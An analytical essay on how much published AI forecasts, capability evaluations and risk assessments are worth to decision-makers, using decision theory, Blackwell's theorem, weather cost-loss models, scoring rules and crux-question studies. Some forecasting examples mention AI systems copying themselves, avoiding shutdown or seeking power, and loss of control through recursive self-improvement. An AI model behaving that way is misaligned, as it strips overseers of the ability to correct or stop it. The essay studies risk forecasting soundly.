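# The value of publishing AI capability and risk assessments to decision-makers

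## What is published about AI, and how it could improve a decision

Research institutes, AI companies and governments publish assessments of AI, which may be forecasts, capability evaluations or risk assessments. The usual argument for publishing them is that they help people make better decisions about AI. Decision theory defines the value of information as the expected gain from deciding with a piece of information instead of without it. Even a careful, correct and widely read assessment brings no gain if nobody chooses differently because of it.

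### Forecasts, capability evaluations and risk assessments

A forecast puts a probability or a date on something that has not happened yet. For example, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11. Every month the institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events). This survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined strictly as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100,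 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The best known comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR uses a set of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times skilled professionals, whom it pays, on most of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage,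 not how long the agent runs. An agent's chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of about that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

By May 2026 the best models were near the limit of what METR's task set could measure, and METR marked values above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update in November. The new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Growth on tasks that a computer can check stayed exponential.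 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives second-hand figures from The Information of about a working week for the horizon and about 3.6 months for the doubling time. The models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

A risk assessment considers what harm might follow from what a system can do. Governments commission some of these assessments. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the work of 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It covers dangers ranging from faked content to loss of control over AI, but recommends no particular policy. Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested the model and what they found.

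Outside bodies also assess developers. The most discussed case of 2026 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to the company's internal data and staff from August 12 to October 29. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's own research, but called that figure very uncertain. The finding bears on risk because it concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

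These categories overlap. METR's study of Anthropic includes a forecast for the following twelve months. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict METR's measurements, and the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

### Who decides, and what they choose between

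Regulators and legislators now face the choice of whether to require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI argues for this requirement in *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how much AI agents speed up the company's own research. The EU's AI Act already builds benchmarks into several key provisions, as Carro, Mester and colleagues point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025).

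Developers choose whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading her colleagues' study that Anthropic had probably already crossed that threshold. Anthropic has to decide whether it agrees and, if so, what protections to apply. Companies that buy AI have to decide whether a system can take over a particular task in their organisation, a simpler choice that Carro and colleagues also mention.

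Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* describes how staff at the foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, often forecast the main outcomes of the grants they approved. For a funder concerned with AI, how to divide a limited budget depends heavily on timing. A belief that AGI is near is a reason to fund a project that tests next year's models rather than the training of new researchers, which may take a decade to produce results, because the testing project will be useful next year if it is useful at all.

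Individuals also make decisions that depend on AI forecasts. A student might have to choose between a five-year doctorate and a job in AI safety that starts immediately. If she goes by the expert panel's median of 2050, she can finish the doctorate almost twenty years before then. After METR's study came out, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, as reported in Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. If she shares that worry, the doctorate looks like a poor plan. Both views were public in the same year, so her choice could depend on which one she came across and which she believed.

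### From publication to outcome

For an assessment to do any good through one of these choices, five things have to happen in order.

| Link | What has to happen | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | An assessment with usable content becomes public | Accuracy, completeness |
| Reach | The people who hold the decision see it | The share of those people who saw it |
| Changed belief | They judge some claim more or less likely than they otherwise would | Their stated probabilities, with and without the assessment |
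| Changed action | They choose something they otherwise would not | The choice, against the likely choice without the assessment |
| Changed outcome | The new choice turns out better than the old one would have | Harm avoided, money well spent, years well used |

News of METR's study of Anthropic has spread well beyond specialists and changed some beliefs, but there is little evidence that it has led to action. METR released the study on November 5, without most of the underlying evidence. Infobae covered it in Spanish and Omni in Swedish, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported the twofold speed-up to radio listeners in the United States. Mowshowitz writes that the study shifted many people towards earlier dates, though he changed his own views only a little because he had already made the large changes. Omni reports calls for at least the US Congress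 to see the full version, but these are not yet a decision by Congress.

Each link depends on the one before it, so a single break stops an assessment from improving the outcome. An official who never hears of a study cannot act on it. One who reads it but already believed everything in it will do what she was going to do anyway. The student may come to think early AGI is twice as likely as she did before and still take the doctorate, because the new probability is not high enough to make the job the better choice. A regulator may require companies to report figures they were about to publish voluntarily, so the new rule does not change the outcome. In each case the assessment adds no value through that decision, however good it is, but it may still add value through another. A study that does not change the student's plans might change a funder's.

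A correct assessment can still lead to a bad decision if the decision-maker misreads it. Suppose a company reads METR's time horizon as the length of job it can safely hand to an AI. METR warns against this reading because its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs do not. Naam estimates the resulting gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and about sixteen minutes inside OpenAI, while an extrapolation of METR's benchmark would suggest tasks 33 to 41 times as long. His ratios are rough because they rest on that extrapolation, on his own adjustment of OpenAI's figures, and on one line of work. But even a gap a quarter of that size would spoil the company's plan.

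### What accuracy, downloads and citations measure

Accuracy matters a great deal, because a false assessment does more damage the more people believe it. But a forecaster can be right for years without anyone in government reading the forecasts. Even a careful assessment can also go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report* was finished on December 5, 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, that were markedly stronger than anything the report covered. Bengio added a note reminding readers that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended. A policymaker who skipped the note would have come away with an outdated view of what AI could do.

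Downloads are only a loose measure of an assessment's reach, which here means the share of relevant decision-makers who see it. If six officials are drafting a rule, a hundred thousand downloads by other people don't increase the assessment's reach for that rule. Those who do see an assessment may see only a shortened version. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the full report on an earlier round of the expert panel gave a very different account from the blog post summarising it. Good Judgment earns its money from human forecasters and the dispute was over when AI would beat them, so it had an interest in the reading less favourable to AI. Whether or not its complaint was fair, a busy official will read the blog post rather than the full report.

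A citation shows that another author knew of a work and used it in their writing. Citations are therefore another measure of reach, mostly among people who don't make the decisions. They can be an early sign of influence if officials later read the citing work, but readers can't tell from the count whether an assessment changed a law or was only mentioned in the introductions of fifty other assessments.

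Open Philanthropy set out two separate goals for its work on forecasting. It wanted to fund better forecasts on questions relevant to high-stakes decisions, and to get the relevant decision-makers to take those forecasts into account. The page also reports 31 grants totaling more than $44 million. These totals measure spending, so they don't show whether either goal was met.

### Prior, posterior and counterfactual

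Three terms are useful for describing what an assessment changed. A decision-maker's prior is the probability she gives a claim before seeing the assessment, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The counterfactual is what she would have believed or done if nobody had published the assessment.

Suppose an official wonders whether Anthropic's models are now improving at least one and a half times as fast as they used to. She thinks it 30% likely before reading METR's study and 80% likely afterwards (these probabilities are invented). The study's effect is the difference between that 80% and what she would have believed without the study, which may not be 30%. Anthropic's system card for a model called Haiku 5.5 had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, as Infobae notes. If she would otherwise have read the card and arrived at 70%, the study raised her estimate by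 ten points. If she would otherwise have come across a confident denial and dropped to 10%, the study raised it by 70 points, which is more than the 50-point difference between her estimates before and after reading it.

People who have changed their minds tend to remember having half known it all along, so it helps to write down what they expect beforehand. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* records a forecast made when the best measured time horizon was about five hours. The forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. METR then estimated about 12 hours for a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader, and the forecaster concluded that the forecast had been too low. Because the earlier numbers were written down, anyone can see how far the expectation had to move.

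Actions need the same comparison, but it is harder to make because a choice usually has several causes. OpenAI reports that the working weeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and staff who moved over from other work. Many risk assessments came out in those months. OpenAI says the growth picked up after its response to a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An institute that had published an assessment could claim some of the increase only by showing that, even after the incident, OpenAI would have moved fewer people, or moved them later, if the assessment had not been published.

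## What information is worth in a single decision

An assessment's value to a decision-maker depends on what she would have done without it and on how bad each possible mistake would be for her. She can use decision theory to combine these into a single number before she sees the assessment.

### A decision about safeguards

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a new AI model needs extra safeguards before release. She puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.2. A dangerous model released without safeguards does harm worth 40, and safeguards cost 10 and prevent all that harm. The numbers are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars.

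| Her loss | Model is dangerous | Model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 10 | 10 |
| No safeguards | 40 | 0 |

With safeguards she loses 10 whatever the model is like. Without them her expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8. If she has to decide now, she should release the model without safeguards.

Safeguards are the better choice when their cost, C, is less than pL, where p is the probability of danger and L is the harm. This means p must be greater than C/L, which is called the action threshold. Here the threshold is 10/40 = 0.25, and her probability of 0.2 is just below it. If the harm were 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.01. If the harm were still 40 but safeguards prevented only half of it, the threshold would double to 0.5.

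### Perfect information

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) uses an imaginary clairvoyant to work out the most that information could be worth. In his example, a company is bidding for a contract without knowing its rivals' lowest bid, which the clairvoyant can reveal. The company should pay the clairvoyant no more than the answer would add to its expected profit.

A clairvoyant could tell the regulator whether the model is dangerous. She would then pay for safeguards only if it was, so her expected loss beforehand would be 0.2 × 10 = 2. The expected value of perfect information is the difference between this and the 8 she expects to lose now:

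EVPI = min(C, pL) − pC = 8 − 2 = 6

No report about this model can be worth more than 6 to her in this decision, so she would do better to decide without one than to pay an institute 7 to settle the question.

### A test that makes mistakes

Real evaluations miss some dangers and raise some false alarms. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.8, so that 80% of dangerous models test positive, and a specificity of 0.9, so that 90% of safe models test negative. Out of 100 models like this one, 20 would be dangerous, and the test would catch 16 and miss four. Of the 80 safe models, eight would test positive and 72 would test negative.

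That makes 24 positive results, of which 16 are correct, so a positive result raises her probability from 0.2 to 16/24, or about 0.67. Four of the 76 models that test negative are dangerous, so a negative result lowers it to 4/76, or about 0.05. Her threshold for requiring safeguards is 0.25, so she requires them after a positive result but not after a negative one.

Over the 100 models she would pay for safeguards 24 times and suffer the harm four times, a total loss of 24 × 10 + 4 × 40 = 400, or 4 per model. The test has lowered her expected loss from 8 to 4, so it is worth 4 to her, two thirds of what perfect information would be worth. In general, if q is her probability after the result,

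value of information = min(C, pL) − E[min(C, qL)]

where E stands for the average over all the results she might get, each weighted by how likely it is. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the same definition for any number of options: the lowest expected loss she can achieve without the information, minus the lowest she can achieve with it.

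The test's value of 4 comes entirely from the positive results. After a negative result, which she will get 76% of the time, she does what she would have done without the test, so it may seem like a waste of time. In 8% of cases the test leaves her worse off, because she pays 10 to guard a safe model. The value of 4 is an average over all cases, so neither a reassuring result nor a false alarm shows that she was wrong to use the test.

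### When a change in belief is worth nothing

Now suppose that instead of the test she reads a report that raises her probability from 0.2 to 0.24. That is still below 0.25, so she still releases the model without safeguards, and the report is worth nothing to this decision. She couldn't have expected the rise before reading the report, because then she should already have raised her probability. Any chance of a rise therefore has to be balanced by a chance of a fall. If the report was equally likely to take her to 0.24 or 0.16, her expected loss with it is the average of 9.6 and 6.4, which is 8, the same as without it.

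A larger change can also be worthless if she starts far enough from the threshold. In the table, the costs and the test stay the same and only her prior varies.

| Prior probability of danger | Choice without information | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No safeguards | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.10 | No safeguards | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | No safeguards | 6 | 4 |
| 0.25 | Either | 7.5 | 5.25 |
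| 0.40 | Safeguards | 6 | 3 |
| 0.60 | Safeguards | 4 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Safeguards | 2 | 0 |

Both values peak when her prior is exactly at the threshold of 0.25, because the two choices then look equally good to her and any evidence will decide between them. If her prior is 0.02, even a positive result raises it only to 0.14, and if it is 0.80, even a negative result lowers it only to 0.47. The test can't change her decision in either case, so she can skip it. At 0.5, where she is most unsure whether the model is dangerous, the test is worth only 1.5, less than a third of its value at 0.25.

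Information that is worthless alone can become valuable in combination. Suppose two teams run tests of the same quality, with unrelated mistakes, for the regulator whose prior is 0.02. One positive result is not enough for her to act, but two would raise her probability to 0.57, so the pair is worth about 0.29 to her even though each test alone is worth nothing. Amin and colleagues describe the same effect with a doctor, an AI system and a very rare disease, where neither source alone can justify treatment. They define the marginal value of a source as what it adds to the information the decision-maker already has, and they prove that this can be any multiple of the source's value alone, from zero upwards. The marginal value is zero if the source only repeats what the decision-maker already knows.

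### Why information cannot hurt, and when it can

If the regulator makes the best use of information, its expected value to her is never below zero, because she can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. This argument depends on several conditions that real decisions often don't meet.

- **The information is free.** If the test costs 5 and is worth 4, she loses 1 by buying it. A free report still takes time to read, and waiting for it can delay a decision that was urgent.
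- **She knows how far to trust it.** She has to know how often the test is wrong, and how much it overlaps with what she already knows. People often treat two sources as independent when both rest on the same evidence, a mistake that economists call correlation neglect. Suppose her prior is 0.02, the test is positive, and she then reads a second report that only repeats the result. If she counts it as new evidence she will go to 0.57 and pay 10 for safeguards, when the expected harm is only about 5.6. Amin and colleagues show that under correlation neglect an informative signal can make decisions worse on average.
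- **She acts on what she now believes.** She changes her probability by the right amount and then chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. Officials may do only part of this, because of habit or politics for example.
- **Nobody else reacts.** Her options, their costs and the chance of harm are the same whether or not the assessment exists. A published assessment may break this condition, since rivals and attackers can read it too.
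- **She cares only about the outcome.** If she dreads bad news, or fears blame for ignoring a warning, then having the information can cost her something even if her decision doesn't change.
- **Her losses are the ones that count.** Suppose the decision belongs to a developer that would bear only half of the harm, which gives it a threshold of 0.5. Its prior is 0.6, so it uses safeguards. A report that is equally likely to take it to 0.8 or 0.4 would lead it to drop them half of the time, when the expected harm to everyone is 16. The report raises society's expected loss from 10 to 13, though the developer is better off.

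### Comparing tests without knowing the decision

A publisher usually doesn't know the possible losses and priors of everyone who will read an assessment, so it would help to know that one evaluation was better than another for all of them. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when this is possible. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, in which one experiment is more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, any expected losses achievable with the second are also achievable with the first. An experiment here is anything, such as a capability evaluation, whose results have probabilities that depend on the true state of the world.

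Blackwell's theorem links this definition to a simpler one. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B exactly when someone could produce B's results from A's by adding random errors, without looking at the world again. Kosenko (2021) writes this as a "garbling" matrix of probabilities that turns A into B. Anyone who has A's result can garble it herself and then do whatever she would have done with B, so she can do at least as well with A. The converse is harder to prove. If B is not a garbled version of A, then B is better for some decision. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for cases with two possible states, such as dangerous and safe. Sherman and Stein extended it to more states for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that limit.

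Suppose a newspaper reports the result of the regulator's test but reverses it one time in ten. A reader in effect has a test with a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.82. For the regulator, with her prior of 0.2, the newspaper's version is worth 3 instead of 4. By Blackwell's theorem, it can't be worth more than the original to any rational reader, whatever she is deciding.

Most pairs of tests are harder to compare. For tests with two outcomes and two possible states, Blackwell's condition is that the better test's positive result must raise the reader's probability at least as much as the other's, and its negative result must lower it at least as much. Suppose the regulator could instead use a more sensitive test, which catches 95% of dangerous models but clears only 60% of safe ones. Neither test is better for everyone, because from a prior of 0.2, a positive result raises her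 probability of danger more with the original test (to 0.67, compared with 0.37), while a negative result lowers it more with the sensitive one (to 0.02, compared with 0.05).

Another regulator has the same prior and the same cost of safeguards but fears a harm of 200. Her threshold is 0.05, so she requires safeguards by default.

| | Correct results | Worth if the harm is 40 | Worth if the harm is 200 |
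|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 88% | 4 | 0 |
| More sensitive test | 67% | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The original test is right much more often, but it is useless to the regulator who fears a harm of 200. Even a negative result leaves her estimated probability of danger at 0.053, slightly above her threshold, so she would still keep the safeguards. The more sensitive test raises many false alarms, but these don't change her decision, because she would keep the safeguards without a test. Its negative results are reliable enough for her to drop the safeguards. A more accurate assessment is not necessarily more valuable, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even when some are worse for the decision-maker.

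Some comparisons between sources of information come out the same for everyone. Blackwell considers a researcher who knows how common two traits are and wants to find out whether they are independent or linked to a known degree. She can sample from any one of four groups, the people with or without each trait. Sampling from the smallest group is best for any decision, so she can design the study without knowing how anyone will use it. Even here, two of the other three options generally can't be ranked against each other.

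### The cost-loss model in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have studied the same decision for about a century as the cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström's work in 1922. A user who fears bad weather, such as ice on a road, can pay C for protection, or do nothing and lose L if the bad weather comes. Her cost-loss ratio, C/L, is her action threshold.

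*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) scores the value of a forecast as 0 if the user does no better than she would by knowing only how often the event usually happens, and 1 if she does as well as she would with a perfect forecast. The regulator's test scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Richardson shows that a yes-or-no forecast scores highest for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the usual frequency of the event. For those users, the score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which for the regulator's test is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The table of priors gives the same answer at the threshold, where the test is worth 5.25 out of a possible 7.5.

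The value of a real forecast varies widely between users. Richardson examined a five-day-ahead forecast by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. Those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from it.

The centre also runs its model many times from slightly different starting points to estimate the probability of rain. This probability forecast was worth more to everyone than the yes-or-no forecast, and it was useful to a much wider range of users, because each could apply their own threshold. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes only a verdict that its model is safe enough to release has applied its own threshold for all its readers. If it published the probability of harm instead, a regulator who fears a harm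 of 200 and one who fears a harm of 40 could each decide for themselves.

Two warnings in the weather literature apply even more strongly to AI, because weather forecasters can check their work every day, while there is no long record of AI disasters to check a forecast against. First, users can take a probability at face value only if it is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Richardson notes that forecasters can usually correct a biased forecast from its past record. Second, CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, warns that a user who picks her threshold from past results may get less value than those results suggested if conditions change or the record was too short.

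### What an accuracy score says about value

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The Brier score can be derived from people's decisions, although it looks unrelated to them.

Set the harm to 1, so that the cost of protection, c, is also the action threshold. A decision-maker who sees a forecast f protects herself if f is above c. Compare her loss with what she would have lost if she had known the outcome:

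- If the event doesn't happen, she has wasted c by protecting herself, which she did if her threshold was below f. Adding up this waste over all thresholds from 0 to f gives f²/2.
- If the event happens, she has lost 1 instead of c, an avoidable loss of 1 − c, if her threshold was above f. Adding this up over all thresholds from f to 1 gives (1 − f)²/2.

In both cases the total is half the squared difference between forecast and outcome. So if action thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Brier score is twice the average decision-maker's avoidable loss. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states this theorem without the factor of two, but the proof in its appendix includes it. The factor doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters, since it doubles everyone's score.

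The result goes back to the 1960s. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, went further and proved that one method covers both simple choices between two actions and all proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster no reason to report anything other than her real probability. Each rule averages decision losses over the possible thresholds, but the weights differ. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives extra weight to those near 0 and 1.

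The regulator's test produces forecasts of 0.67 or 0.05, which have an expected Brier score of about 0.091, compared with 0.16 for always forecasting 0.2. If the harm is 40 and the cost of safeguards could be anything from 0 to 40, the average decision-maker gains about 1.4 from the test. The regulator, whose safeguards cost 10, gains 4, while someone whose safeguards cost 2 gains nothing. The Brier score gives the correct average gain, but it doesn't show how much either of these decision-makers gains.

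For rare events, the average across users can be badly misleading. Richardson gives the example of more than 20 millimetres of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time. The forecast had a Brier skill score of only 0.06. This version of the score measures improvement over always forecasting the usual frequency, and it equals the share of the possible savings that users would make as a group if their cost-loss ratios were evenly spread. Yet users with low ratios got up to about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. Nearly all the ratios Richardson collected from real decisions were low, such as 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. AI catastrophes would presumably also be rare and costly compared with the precautions, so a forecast of one could be useful despite a poor Brier skill score.

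The choice of score can also change which forecaster looks best. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who all forecast the same 21 world events. The forecaster who came third on the Brier score came last on the logarithmic score, because she often gave extreme probabilities and some of them were wrong. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15. The sample is small, but it shows that a ranking of forecasters depends on whose decisions the score represents.

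Flores and colleagues show that accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, measures the losses of a decision-maker whose threshold is exactly 0.5, for whom a false alarm is as bad as a miss. They used an AI model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and at two of the conferences more than half of the papers that tested yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Few used the Brier score. They propose averaging losses only over the thresholds that real decision-makers might have. A doctor, for example, might order a biopsy at a cancer risk somewhere between 5% and 20%, but would never wait until it reached 90%.

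This can reverse the ranking of two tests. Over all thresholds, the regulator's original test does better than the more sensitive one, with a Brier score of 0.091 against 0.129. But if the decision-makers would all act at a probability between 0.01 and 0.10, as they might for a very serious harm, the more sensitive test is worth nearly twice as much to them on average as the original.

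## Measuring how far an answer would change beliefs

An institute that doesn't know what decisions its readers face can still estimate how far an assessment would change their beliefs. It can calculate the belief-based value of information, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about a question, without specifying a decision. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who used Claude Shannon's information theory to measure how much a scientist learns from an experiment.

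Forecasters apply the measure to crux questions, which are nearer-term questions whose answers would shift beliefs about a larger question. A capability evaluation can answer a crux question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger of AI. One of the strongest cruxes that would be answered by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown.

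### Entropy and the safeguards test

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define the value of a crux question Q for a larger question U as the entropy of U now, minus its expected entropy once the answer to Q is known:

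VOI(Q, U) = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀)

Here q is the probability that the answer to Q is yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of U after a yes and after a no.

The regulator in the safeguards example starts with a probability of danger of 0.2, which has an entropy of 0.722 bits. Her test comes back positive 24% of the time and takes her to 0.67, with an entropy of 0.918. Otherwise it takes her to 0.05, with an entropy of 0.297. The test is therefore worth

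0.722 − 0.24 × 0.918 − 0.76 × 0.297 ≈ 0.28 bits

A positive result leaves her less certain than she was before, because 0.67 is closer to an even chance than 0.2 is. Yet this is the result that changes her decision. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence removes the oddity by measuring the size of the change itself. For a move from p to p′ it is

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

which is never negative. The positive result scores 0.74 bits and the negative one 0.13, and weighted by how often they occur, they average 0.28 bits again. Dai and colleagues prove that the average KL divergence always equals the expected fall in entropy, provided that the possible new probabilities average out to the old one.

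### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this measure to look for good questions about AI risk. Their larger question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer asked for a probability of extinction, then for events, usually at three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a great deal. The answers were used to draw a conditional tree, a diagram whose branches show how the probability changes if an event happens or doesn't.

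The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions with exact criteria for answering yes or no. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question. After these judgments had narrowed the list, they spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely a yes was and how likely extinction would be if the answer was yes. They did the same for ten questions that the researchers had chosen, mainly for their popularity, from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

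Scores in bits would have been hard to compare between people, because someone who is nearly certain has little uncertainty to lose. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% on average, and a separate group of 11 concerned experts put it at 16.8%. Learning for certain whether extinction will happen would remove only 0.025 bits of uncertainty for someone at 0.25%, compared with 0.65 bits for someone at 16.8%. The study's main metric, the percentage of maximum, therefore divides each person's score by the entropy of their starting probability. The regulator's test, for example, removes 0.28 of her 0.72 bits, or 38% of the maximum.

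The best questions about extinction scored far lower than that with the superforecasters.

| What would have to happen | By | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, which no human intended, and experts see no real fall in the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% |
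| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Experts conclude that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be practical and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.37% |

The highest-scoring platform question, about success in making superhuman AI do what people want, scored 0.28%. Nine of the 13 interview questions that got a full rating scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platform (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

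The comparison is biased towards the interview questions, as McCaslin and colleagues partly acknowledge. People on forecasting platforms give their attention to questions that interest them, whether or not those questions bear on extinction. Most of the 13 interview questions had also already been selected for informativeness, and much of the data used to select them came from the same eight superforecasters. The result supports the modest conclusion that people who look for informative questions find better ones than people who don't.

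The ranking within the table is much weaker evidence. The 3.55% score for the question about AI systems keeping people from their money and votes comes largely from one superforecaster. This person thought the event only 0.5% likely, but would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a score of 25%. The other seven scores average about 0.5%, and three of those forecasters would not have changed their estimate at all. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

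The experts also valued different questions from the superforecasters. Their highest-scoring question was whether the world would still lack an AGI that passes tests of alignment in 2070, which scored 14.71% with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters. The pathogen question scored 1.37% with the superforecasters and 0.18% with the experts. Some of this difference is probably noise, because there were only four to six experts per question. But a question's belief-based value, like the value of the regulator's test in the previous section, varies with what the reader already thinks.

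Another problem is that the scores are people's predictions of their own future opinions. Some superforecasters at first gave the event and extinction together a higher probability than extinction alone, which is impossible. Two superforecasters changed their estimates of extinction between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one from 1% to 4.2% and the other from 0.1% to 0.4%. This raised the average of the seven who answered the later survey to 0.94%, a bigger proportional change than most of the questions were predicted to cause, even though none of the questions had resolved. Nobody yet knows how well the scores predict real changes of mind. The researchers suggest asking the participants again after 2030 to see whether they respond to the answers as they expected.

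### Market prices in place of stated beliefs

*CruxBench*, by Dai and colleagues, tests how well AI models come up with crux questions. It takes beliefs from Polymarket, a site where people bet on world events, instead of asking people what they would think. If a contract that pays a dollar for a yes costs 24 cents, the market's probability is about 24%. The 293 larger questions are not mainly about AI. One was whether the items stolen from the Louvre would be recovered by the end of 2025.

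For each question, the researchers picked a window of up to 30 days and gave eight AI models the same news articles from before the window. Each model had to propose one crux that would resolve within the window. Another AI model then searched the news for each crux's answer and when it became known. Its results matched those of human checkers on 92.6% of a sample. The prior was the average market price over the 24 hours before the answer became known, and the posterior was the average over the 24 hours after.

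This gives only part of what the formula needs. If French police arrest a suspect, the market shows what bettors believe after the arrest, but not what they would have believed without one or how likely they thought an arrest was. That isn't enough to calculate the value of a single crux. But the KL divergence of the observed change is correct on average, so the mean over many cruxes estimates how informative a model's questions are in general. A crux that nobody could resolve scored zero.

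| Source of the crux | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| A random hour in the window | 0.007 |
| The best hour, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

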